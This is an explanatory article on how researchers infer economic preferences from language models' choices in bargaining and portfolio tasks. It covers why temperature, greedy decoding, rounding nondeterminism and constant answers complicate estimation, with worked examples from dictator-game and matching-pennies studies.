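# Measuring language models' preferences when their answers do not vary

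## How a language model makes a choice and how a preference is inferred from it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it builds an answer piece by piece, scoring a long list of possible next pieces at every step. In the past few years, economists have started to treat some of these answers as choices. They ask a model to divide a sum of money or pick between two investments, then infer a trade-off from its answer, such as how much money it gives up for a more equal split or how much return it gives up for less risk. The method comes from experiments on people, whose answers differ from person to person and from day to day. A language model can give exactly the same answer every time, and the usual statistical methods work poorly without variation.

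### From scores to words

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, does not change from one question to the next. At each step the model processes all the text so far and computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so they need converting before they can serve as probabilities. The standard conversion is the softmax formula:

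P(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that the person running the model can often set. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again for the next position.

Suppose that only three tokens matter, the labels A, B and C, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

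| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

The logits are the same in every row, but temperature changes how strongly the gaps between them affect the probabilities. The odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/T), so A is 2.7 times as likely as B at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. Only the gaps matter, so adding five to all three logits would leave the table unchanged. No temperature makes B more likely than A. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. At exactly zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so "temperature zero" in practice means taking the highest-scoring token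 every time, which is usually called deterministic or greedy decoding.

Many systems offer a second setting, top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens. Softmax gives a little probability even to the many tokens that would make no sense as the next word, and over a long text those small chances add up to mistakes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed drawing only from the "nucleus" of likely tokens, which ranges from one token to about a thousand depending on the step. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. The software drops the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

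With p = 0.9 and T = 1 in the example above, A and B together reach 91%, so C is excluded and the probabilities of A and B rise to roughly 73% and 27%. With p = 0.6, A passes the threshold alone, so the answer is always A even though the temperature is still 1.

### The tasks

Most of this research borrows a few simple tasks from experimental economics.

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about her own money gives nothing.

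In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and neither receives anything otherwise. A self-interested responder takes any positive amount, since the alternative is zero, and a self-interested proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, reported the first experiment with the game. People do not play the ultimatum game or the dictator game the way self-interest predicts. Across many studies, dictators give away a little over a quarter of the money on average, while proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40%, and responders reject roughly one offer in six.

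The veto makes a generous offer hard to interpret, because a proposer who offers half may care about the other player or may just fear a rejection. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, chose the dictator game for this reason when they tested ten open-weight models. In their version, unlike the textbook one, Player B can reject the offer, but Player A then keeps the whole pot, so a rejection cannot hurt A and the self-interested offer is still zero. They also ran a "pie game", in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B picks which one to take. Selfish and fair-minded players both divide the pot equally in this game, so an answer of 0.5 can be evidence of fairness in the dictator game but not here.

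The third task is a forced choice between two options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used menus such as a choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return swings) of 10%, and portfolio B, with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt tells the model to reply with A or B only. A self-interested player choosing between "$10 for you, nothing for the other player" and "$5 each" would take the $10. Self-interest alone doesn't determine her choice between the two portfolios, because all the money is hers either way. She takes B if she cares only about the average return, and A if she dislikes risk enough.

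### Stated offers and picks from a menu

These tasks produce two kinds of data, and the difference matters a good deal once answers stop varying.

In the experiments of Cook and colleagues the model states an offer. The prompt describes the game, asks "What do you choose for p?", and tells the model to return a number between 0.0 and 1.0 in a fixed format. Half or 45% or 0.013 are all open to it. The number usually takes several tokens to write, and each depends on the ones before. If a model writes 0.45 as "0", then ".", then "45", the probability of that offer is the product of three softmax probabilities:

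P(0.45) = P("0") × P("." after "0") × P("45" after "0.")

Some of the prompts also ask for a written rationale before the number. The offer then depends on the rationale too, so a chance difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different offer.

A pick from a menu is much shorter. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with an unfinished sentence, "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. One softmax distribution then contains the whole decision, including how close the other option came. But a single pick carries little information. A stated offer of 0.45 is a position on a scale, whereas "B" shows only which side of a line the model is on, and the researcher drew that line when writing the menu. One token also leaves no room for deliberation. Buchanan and Foster compare such choices to the fast, associative human thinking that psychologists call System 1, and a model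 that reasons at length before it answers might choose differently.

### From choices to a preference

Economists infer preferences from choices using the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in the 1930s and Sydney Afriat extended in the 1960s. If a person's choices are consistent with one another, some utility function describes them. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every option, and the person always chooses the available option with the highest number. To find the function, the researcher assumes its general form and looks for the version that fits the choices.

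The portfolio menu shows how this works. Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return (the standard deviation squared plus μ squared), and β is the weight on risk, the number they want to find. A positive β means the chooser dislikes risk. Writing returns as fractions, portfolio A has μ = 0.05 and R = 0.0125, and portfolio B has μ = 0.12 and R = 0.0544. B offers 0.07 more return at the cost of 0.0419 more R, so B has the higher value only if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. A chooser who takes B has revealed that much about her β and no more.

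If B's expected return is cut to 8%, the dividing line moves down to about 0.88. A chooser who took B before and takes A now must have a β between 0.88 and 1.67, and further menus can narrow the range. This information comes from the change in the chooser's answer when the terms changed.

Real choosers do not always make the same choice when given the same options. Researchers therefore usually add a random shock to the value of each option, which gives a random utility model, and look for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. When a model's internals are open to inspection, Buchanan and Foster can fit the utility function to the logits instead of the choices. For divisions of money, Cook and colleagues use a function equal to the money a player keeps minus a penalty for inequality.

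All of this depends on the choices being consistent. If a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can reproduce that ranking, and a trading partner could charge the chooser a small fee for each swap around the cycle until the money ran out. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model's skill at answering factual questions does not guarantee coherent choice, since there is no correct answer to find when two goals conflict. In their tests of twelve models, such cycles were rare or absent, although moving an option to another place in the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it.

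In this research, a "preference" is a regularity in behaviour. A model has a preference for equal splits if it tends to produce them in a pattern that some utility function describes. This doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. Cook and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models are not sentient and want nothing, but the measurement doesn't need that premise, because someone who thought the models had feelings would compute the same β from the same answers.

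A regularity in a model's choices counts as a preference in the behavioural sense wherever it comes from. When Cook and colleagues asked Microsoft's model Phi 4 to justify an offer of 0.4, it mentioned that offers of around 40 to 50% are commonly accepted. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, a rejection would have left it with the entire pot. The most likely explanation is that the model was drawing on published research about bargaining, and Cook and colleagues warn that such background knowledge can contaminate the results. The offer is still evidence of a preference, but further tests are needed to show whether the pattern would persist in a setting that looks less like a textbook example.

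### Why anyone measures this

Language models have begun to make purchases for users. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT, so that AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) can buy from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details.

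For now, users approve each ChatGPT Wallet purchase with a security check. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let agents buy things without approval, within spending limits and categories set beforehand, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. In a survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), only 31% of respondents said they were likely to let an agent buy something without reviewing the purchase first.

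Even when a shopper has to approve the purchase, the model still makes many of the choices. *Who picked this gift?* (The Business Times, 2026) describes agents that already compare prices and draw up shortlists. A shopper who approves the final item never sees most of what the agent passed over, or how it traded price against quality, or quick delivery against a better return policy. Walmart lets customers limit an agent to $50, $100 or $200, but a spending cap doesn't settle those trade-offs either, because many different purchases fit under it.

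Shopping is the most visible case, but probably not the one with the highest stakes. Buchanan and Foster list negotiating for a client, analyzing information used to decide who gets a loan, and advising households on saving and investing. People who delegate such work can't specify in advance what they would want in every situation, so the model follows its default when their instructions don't cover one. If thousands of people delegate to the same model, they all get the same default, which can start to influence how a whole market allocates resources.

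Dividing money raises a further problem because the recipient also has views. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. When the recipient could not refuse, participants judged offers from a model acting for someone else to be less appropriate than offers from a person.

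Researchers measure how a model weighs risk against return, or its own side's money against someone else's, by asking it the same kinds of question many times and studying how its answers vary. Sometimes the answers don't vary. The model may pick B a hundred times out of a hundred, or offer the same share of the pot regardless of the pot's size and who is asking. It could have a very firm preference, but the temperature setting could also produce this result, as could a question so easy that models with different preferences would answer it the same way, so it is unclear what the repeated answer reveals about the model's preferences.

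## What deterministic decoding removes and what it leaves

Deterministic decoding is a rule for choosing the next token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write it as

y_t = argmax_w P(w | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_<t is the text the model has written so far, and argmax picks out the token w with the highest probability. The model still computes probabilities at every step, exactly as it does when sampling is on, but the software no longer draws from them.

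People often use "temperature zero" as shorthand for three different conditions: the software makes no random draws, the model gives the same output on every run, and the answer doesn't depend on how the researcher worded the question. Deterministic decoding guarantees only that there are no random draws.

Temperature alone does not determine whether a model repeats its output exactly. A model sampling at temperature 1 can do so because the software gets its "random" numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a sampled answer is a deterministic function of its inputs once the seed, model, context and numerical environment are fixed. Conversely, a model at temperature zero can give different outputs to the same prompt because of how computers round numbers. A shopping agent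 might not even get the same prompt twice, since its context can include web pages, prices and stored memories that change between runs.

Deterministic decoding also does not remove variance caused by the prompt. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested older models on Stag Hunt. In this game, two players each choose between a joint hunt, which pays most if both take part, and a safer hunt alone. GPT-3.5 chose option B every time when the prompt listed B first, but only 33% of the time, averaged over several versions of the game, when it listed A first. Temperature does not change which token is most likely, so at temperature zero GPT-3.5 would still have chosen B in every version when B was listed first and A in at least some versions when A was listed first, even if its answer to each prompt never varied.

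### The case for the temperature-zero answer

Someone who wants to know what a model favours could argue as follows:

1. The model's weights don't change between runs, so for a given prompt its scores for the possible answers don't change either. Whatever preference the model has is in those scores.
2. Sampling adds a random draw, which comes from the software and not from the model. The draw is noise.
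3. Temperature zero removes the draw and leaves the scores as they were.
4. The temperature-zero answer is therefore the model's real preference, and asking once is enough.

When the model makes its choice in a single token, as in Buchanan and Foster's menus, greedy decoding returns the option the model is most likely to pick at any temperature, so the answer shows which option ranks first on that prompt. Greedy decoding also needs only one request instead of a hundred. It removes the variation that comes from sampling, whereas experimenters who study people can't switch off a subject's inattention or changes of mood.

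The weak step in this argument is treating the random draw as noise, because the model supplies the probabilities that the software draws from. If one model gives portfolio B a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, temperature zero hides the difference by making both choose B every time. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a language model implements a probability distribution over answers, so a single answer per prompt describes it poorly. They also argue that deterministic inference harms reasoning and hides safety problems. Their experiments don't involve preferences, but the point about distributions applies to any question with more than one possible answer.

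If a company runs a model at temperature zero, the greedy answer to a prompt is what its customers will get, apart from differences caused by rounding. But that answer is not enough to establish how strongly the model favours an option, which offer it is most likely to make, or what it would usually conclude after thinking.

### Near ties

Suppose a model's logits for portfolios A and B are 2.00 and 1.99. At temperature 1, it picks A about 50.2% of the time. A second model has logits of 8 and 1 and picks A 99.9% of the time. At temperature zero, both models always pick A, so their answers don't distinguish them, although the gap between their logits would. An economist using a random utility model would call the first model almost indifferent, and a trivial change to the prompt might reverse its choice.

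Near ties seem to be common in small models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers agreed. At temperature 0.3, models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were typically consistent on 50 to 80% of the questions. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96 to 99% of a set of general-knowledge questions.

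Sampling at temperature 0.3 widens the gaps between answers' probabilities compared with temperature 1. If a model splits 80 to 20 between two answers at 0.3, the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 1 they would be 4^0.3, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a split of roughly 60 to 40. So when a small model's answers varied at 0.3, another answer was usually close to the top one in probability at temperature 1, and a single run at temperature zero would not have shown this.

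These questions were factual, though, and training pushes a model towards the right answer when there is one. The question of how much return to give up for less risk has no right answer, so near ties could be more common on questions like that, or rarer if training has given the model a stock answer.

### Numbers written one token at a time

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it may not produce the most likely answer. This matters when a model states an offer, because a number can take several tokens.

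Suppose that a model dividing $100 offers 40 with probability 0.22, 45 with probability 0.18 and 50 with probability 0.35. Offers that start with other digits account for the remaining 0.25, and each digit is a separate token. The likeliest offer is 50 by a wide margin, but greedy decoding never reaches it:

| Step | Probabilities | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | "4": 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40; "5": 0.35; all others together: 0.25 | "4" |
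| Second digit, after "4" | "0": 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55; "5": 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45 | "0" |

The model writes 40, an offer it would make only 22% of the time if it sampled. It doesn't write 50 because 40 and 45 both start with 4, and their combined probability makes 4 the most likely first digit. Choosing 4 rules out 50 before the model scores the second digit.

If the vocabulary instead had a single token for each two-digit number, the same probabilities would give a greedy offer of 50. Two models with identical probabilities for every offer could therefore appear to have different attitudes to fairness, just because their vocabularies split numbers differently. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can avoid this by multiplying them to get the probability of each complete offer. Even then, the most likely offer is an incomplete summary, since 65% of the time this model would offer something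 other than 50.

A menu with one-token labels doesn't have this problem, but we learn less from each answer.

### One chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same choice. The probability of an answer a is a sum over all the chains r that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) × P(a | r)

Greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning to one answer. Suppose a model in the dictator game can open its reasoning in three ways. With probability 0.40 it starts from the idea of a fair split and offers 50. With probability 0.35 it starts from the other player's lack of power, and with probability 0.25 it starts from what a rational player would do. Both of these openings lead to an offer of 10. With sampling, the model would offer 10 in 60% of runs. If each opening starts with a different token, greedy decoding always selects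 the fair-split opening because it is the most probable, and the model offers 50 every time.

Something similar happens in mathematics. Researchers can sample several chains of reasoning from a model and take the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. Joshi and colleagues describe large gains from it on a standard set of maths problems, which suggests that a single greedy chain often misses the answer most sampled chains reach. The size of the effect is hard to guess for a bargaining offer, because there is no correct value for the chains to agree on.

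Long reasoning also contains many points where two tokens are nearly equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap in probability between the top two tokens was often tiny in models trained to reason. Greedy decoding settles each near tie the same way every time, and the final choice depends on all of them.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

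So far this has assumed that temperature zero at least produces the same text on every run. On most commercial services it doesn't.

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Every logit is the result of many additions, and doing them in a different order can give slightly different logits.

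*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order of additions changes mainly because the set of requests changes. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers because other people were using the service. A common explanation is that GPUs run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because the usual software does the same additions in the same order when given exactly the same set of requests.

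To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds on a task that took the standard software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program researchers can use to run models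 on their own machines.

Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that answers can still differ between types. Yuan and colleagues ran the same tests with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. The variation disappeared when they used more precise arithmetic.

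These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't affect the answer. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues tested when they matter by running each prompt 50 times alongside varying batches of other prompts and recording the probability of each token. They used open models of up to 12 billion parameters on a single chip. The variation in probability was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

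The softmax formula explains the pattern. With two options, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the logits, and a small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the same rounding error changes p about 25 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.99. Unlike a change of temperature, rounding error can also change which token is most likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

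If a model's one-token pick from a menu changes between runs at temperature zero, the two options were probably close in probability. But the share of runs that produced each option is not an estimate of the model's choice probabilities. "Queens" and "New York City" must have been almost equally probable for rounding to reverse their order, yet the split was 992 to 8, and it depended on how busy the server was. An analyst who treated that split as ordinary sampling variance would conclude that the model strongly favoured one of two almost equal options.

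### Commercial models without a temperature setting

Researchers can no longer choose deterministic decoding for many of the newest commercial models. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to its migration guide for developers, any request to that model or a later one, including Claude Opus 5, returns an error if it sets a non-default temperature or top-p. Anthropic adds that even on its earlier models, temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

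OpenAI has also restricted these settings. Users in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reported that GPT-5 rejected the temperature setting. GPT-5.2 accepted it with reasoning switched off, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September, developers can't set the temperature or top-p, turn reasoning off or see token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't announce the return of any of these options.

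Google at first strongly recommended, but did not require, leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 (*New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). By July 2026, the developer Vincent Schmalbach reported, the setting had no effect on two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google planned to have future generations reject it. If Google kept to that plan, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available in October, rejects the setting.

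For a researcher, a temperature setting that the service ignores is worse than one it rejects. An error stops the experiment, but if the service ignores the setting, the answers look normal, and a paper could report them as temperature-zero results when the model was sampling at Google's default temperature.

The one-token menu is also harder to use on these models. Anthropic no longer lets developers write the opening words of the model's reply, which was a simple way to make the next token the choice. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says users can't turn off that model's reasoning, so the model can reason before giving even a bare "A" or "B". By default, the developer doesn't see the text of that reasoning.

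Researchers can still repeat a question and count the answers, but the counts describe the model only at the setting the provider has chosen. Nobody outside the company can change that setting to see how much of the variation in answers it causes. Earlier results at temperature zero can't be replicated on the newer models, so work that depends on deterministic decoding has to use open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, but the model behind ChatGPT's shopping features is closed.

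When users can no longer set the temperature, a constant answer becomes more informative in one respect, because greedy decoding can't be the cause. Suppose that a model samples independently each time and gives the same answer 100 times out of 100. If all the other answers together had a probability of 3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so their true probability is most likely lower. The calculation fails if the service stores answers and reuses them when a question is repeated. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because a provider may do this without disclosing it.

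## Degenerate responses: what they are and where they have appeared

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a number, such as an average, a correlation or the weight β on risk. Answers are degenerate when they have no variation, or almost none, in the quantity the estimator needs. Whether answers are degenerate depends on which prompts the researcher used and which number they want, so the same answers can be useless for one purpose and good for another.

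Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, asked ten models to stand in for people who took a Korean survey about instant noodles in 2010. The survey described twelve promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one brand, and asked whether the respondent would buy any noodles, which brand, and how many packs. Four models answered that they would buy under all twelve promotions. Their purchase rates therefore could not be correlated with the human rates across promotions, because a correlation with a constant is undefined. Their average error was still only 4.8 percentage points, because nearly all the human respondents chose to buy noodles too. The same four models did vary their answers about which brand to buy, and these answers had correlations of 0.58 to 0.86 with the human pattern.

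### Kinds of degenerate response

In the mildest case, a model gives the same answer every time the researcher repeats a prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o opinion-poll questions while it played various respondents. They repeated 100 combinations of question and persona 50 times each at temperature 1, and in 57% of the combinations the answer never changed. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found similarly little variation in two other models, whose answers to a repeated prompt varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with the same profile.

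Answers that barely vary when a prompt is repeated can still differ a lot between prompts. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game against people or other AI models, for stakes from $10 to $10,000. They started with 100 repetitions of each prompt and cut the number to 50 because the answers varied so little. But when Google's Gemma 3 27B played for itself against another AI, it offered about 50% of a $10 pot and, on the trend line they fitted, about 5% of a $10,000 pot. An estimator that compares answers across prompts can use this large difference.

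The problem is worse when the answer stays the same while the stakes and the wording change, because comparing prompts doesn't help either. Theory predicts some constancy of this sort, though. Cook and colleagues use a utility function that depends only on each player's share, so a chooser who follows it would offer the same share of $10 as of $10,000. They treat indifference to the size of the pot as a sign of consistency.

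An answer can also be at the edge of the allowed range. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), LLaMA 2 13B rejected every offer in the ultimatum game, in 100 samples per setting at temperature 1. The study used the responses to estimate an "envy parameter", the strength of a player's dislike of getting less than the other player, and this model's estimate was too large to show on the chart. A responder can't do more than reject everything, so the answers give no upper limit for the parameter.

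Answers can also cluster in the middle of the range. In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earning money for each one but losing it all if one of them contains the bomb. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened exactly 50. Opening k boxes pays k with probability (100 − k)/100, so a risk-neutral player would open 50 to maximize expected earnings, but 50 is also the obvious choice for a player who hasn't done the calculation.

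Sometimes a model always chooses the same position or label, which is easy to miss. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested models on matching pennies, a game in which each of two players picks one of two actions. One player does better if the actions match, and the other does better if they differ. When the prizes were symmetric and neither action had an advantage, Google's Gemma 4 31B, playing the matching side with reasoning on at temperature 1, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the pooled data show an exact 50–50 split and look as though the model randomized. The pattern is visible only when the replies are sorted by which action was listed first.

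Finally, some replies are not valid answers. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers in which the amounts kept and given away didn't add up to the pot. Foster kept a temperature setting only if at least 95% of the replies in a first batch were valid. These rules are sensible, but discarding replies can also make a model's answers look constant. Suppose a model offers zero in 60 of 100 runs and writes a paragraph about fairness, without giving a number, in the other 40. The cleaned data would contain 60 zeros and no record of the other 40 replies.

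### Gemma 3 in the dictator game

The clearest case in bargaining comes from Cook and colleagues, who gave each model 120 versions of their dictator game, in which a rejected offer leaves the whole pot with Player A. The prompts varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to give a rationale, and the model's role. For the first role, the prompt described a pot to divide "between us". For the second, it described Players A and B and added "You are Player A". For the third, it asked the model to help Player A decide.

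Adding up the coefficients of their regression gives the following average offers, as a percentage of the pot, for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale. The figures ignore the pot's size, which made little difference.

| Model | Adviser to Player A | "You are Player A" | "Between us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
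| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |

Most models offered close to an even split in at least one role, but Gemma 3 offered zero in all 120 prompts. Cook and colleagues could not estimate its aversion to inequality from these answers, so they left it out of their table of parameters and suggested that the aversion was "quite low".

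The adviser prompts provide weaker evidence because only they state that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. A zero there may just show that the model followed the instruction, and four other models also offered 6% or less in that role. The zeros in the other two roles are stronger evidence because those prompts did not include that objective, and because Llama 4 Scout, which offered 1% as an adviser, gave away nearly half the pot as a player.

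Cook and colleagues don't report the temperature of these baseline runs. Deterministic decoding alone couldn't explain the zeros, because the prompts differed in role, pot and format. The missing temperature matters more for judging how close Gemma 3 came to offering something else.

In the pie game, where the other player picks which share to take, Gemma 3 divided the pot almost equally. It also made offers above zero in some other versions of the dictator game that changed the wording or assigned it a persona. So it wasn't writing zero whenever a prompt asked for a number.

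### GPT-3.5 and the "correct answer" effect

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran into the same problem several years earlier. For *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, they repeated 14 psychology studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that re-ran well-known experiments, with GPT-3.5 in place of human participants. They ran each study about 1,000 times on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 at its default temperature of 1.0. They had to abandon the planned analysis in six of the 14 studies because the answers to a central question barely varied.

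Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect because GPT-3.5 answered questions of taste and morality about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. They applied the label when at least 99% of runs gave the same answer, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. For a choice between two one-token labels at temperature 1, 99% corresponds to a logit gap of about 4.6. Sampling was on, so deterministic decoding can't explain the uniform answers.

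One study offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite movie star. All 1,040 runs chose the kiss, whether the prize was certain or had only a 1% chance. Another study asked about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In 36% of runs, GPT-3.5 answered that diverting the trolley was permissible, but in every run it answered that pushing a man into the trolley's path was impermissible. These answers plainly show the contrast that the original experimenters were looking for, but Park and colleagues couldn't construct the statistic they had planned because the answer about pushing the man never changed.

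When answers vary only slightly, the statistic can still be computed, but it can mislead. In a study of how generous different gifts seem, the effect size was 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. The effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, so a very small spread inflates it.

Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options for nine of the uniform answers. At least 90% of runs still gave the same answer in six cases, but not in the other three. In the original order, 99.6% of runs described GPT-3.5 as strongly conservative, and in the reverse order 99.3% described it as strongly liberal. Both times it had picked the last option on the list. The share of runs choosing a 1% chance of the kiss fell from 100% to 54%. The verdict on pushing the man held up under reversal and when the prompt assigned the model a random age, religion,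 race and education. Uniformity alone therefore didn't show which answers depended on the content of the question.

### What might explain a constant answer

The simplest explanation for Gemma 3's zeros is a strong preference. If a model puts almost no weight on the other player's money, zero is the best offer in every role and for every pot. The pie game fits this explanation, because an equal split is the selfish choice there. People can also be nearly unanimous when one option looks much better. In the human experiment that Foster's game copies, 96% of players in one role chose the action with the enlarged prize.

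But a model can also give the same answer repeatedly when it has little or no reason to. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. These results don't show that GPT-4o strongly prefers 42. They also told it to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. A slight preference for keeping the money might likewise produce the same answer every time.

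Raising the amount the other player receives for each dollar Gemma 3 gives up, say from $2 to $10 to $1,000, would help to separate these possibilities. A model with a strong but limited preference for its own money should start giving at some point. If Gemma 3 never does, either it puts no weight on the other player's money or its answer of zero doesn't come from weighing the two payoffs.

Gemma 3 may instead have matched the question to a textbook problem. One of its rationales described a minimal offer and added, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." A proposer has to make that bet in the ultimatum game, but not in this one. Gemma 3's rationale, like Phi 4's defense of its 40% offer, seems to draw on the literature about the wrong game. Gemma 3's answer matches what the theory predicts, however, while Phi 4's matches what people do.

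A rationale is weak evidence of how a model arrived at its offer, as Araujo and Uhlig warn. Yet they concluded from their own models' rationales that "Parrot Mode", in which a model just repeats published results, played little or no role. That conclusion seems too confident given their warning. A better test would keep the payoffs and disguise the game. If the zeros depend on the models recognizing the game, they should become less common as it gets harder to recognize, provided that the disguise doesn't also change how close the two players seem to be.

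Park and colleagues also suggest that the model may treat a question of taste as if it had a correct answer. The best evidence comes from matching pennies, because the textbook solution is to randomize. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies from games with unequal prizes. In all of them, the model worked out the right probabilities and then argued for a single action, in one case with the words "But since I have to pick one." Gemma 4 knew the textbook solution and didn't follow it, so recognition alone can't explain the constant answer. It may have been looking for the action it could best defend.

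Foster then gave the models an optional tool that returns random numbers. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Offering the tool is a useful way to distinguish two constant answers that look alike. Once Gemma 4 could randomize, it stopped defaulting to the first-listed action but kept choosing the action with the larger prize.

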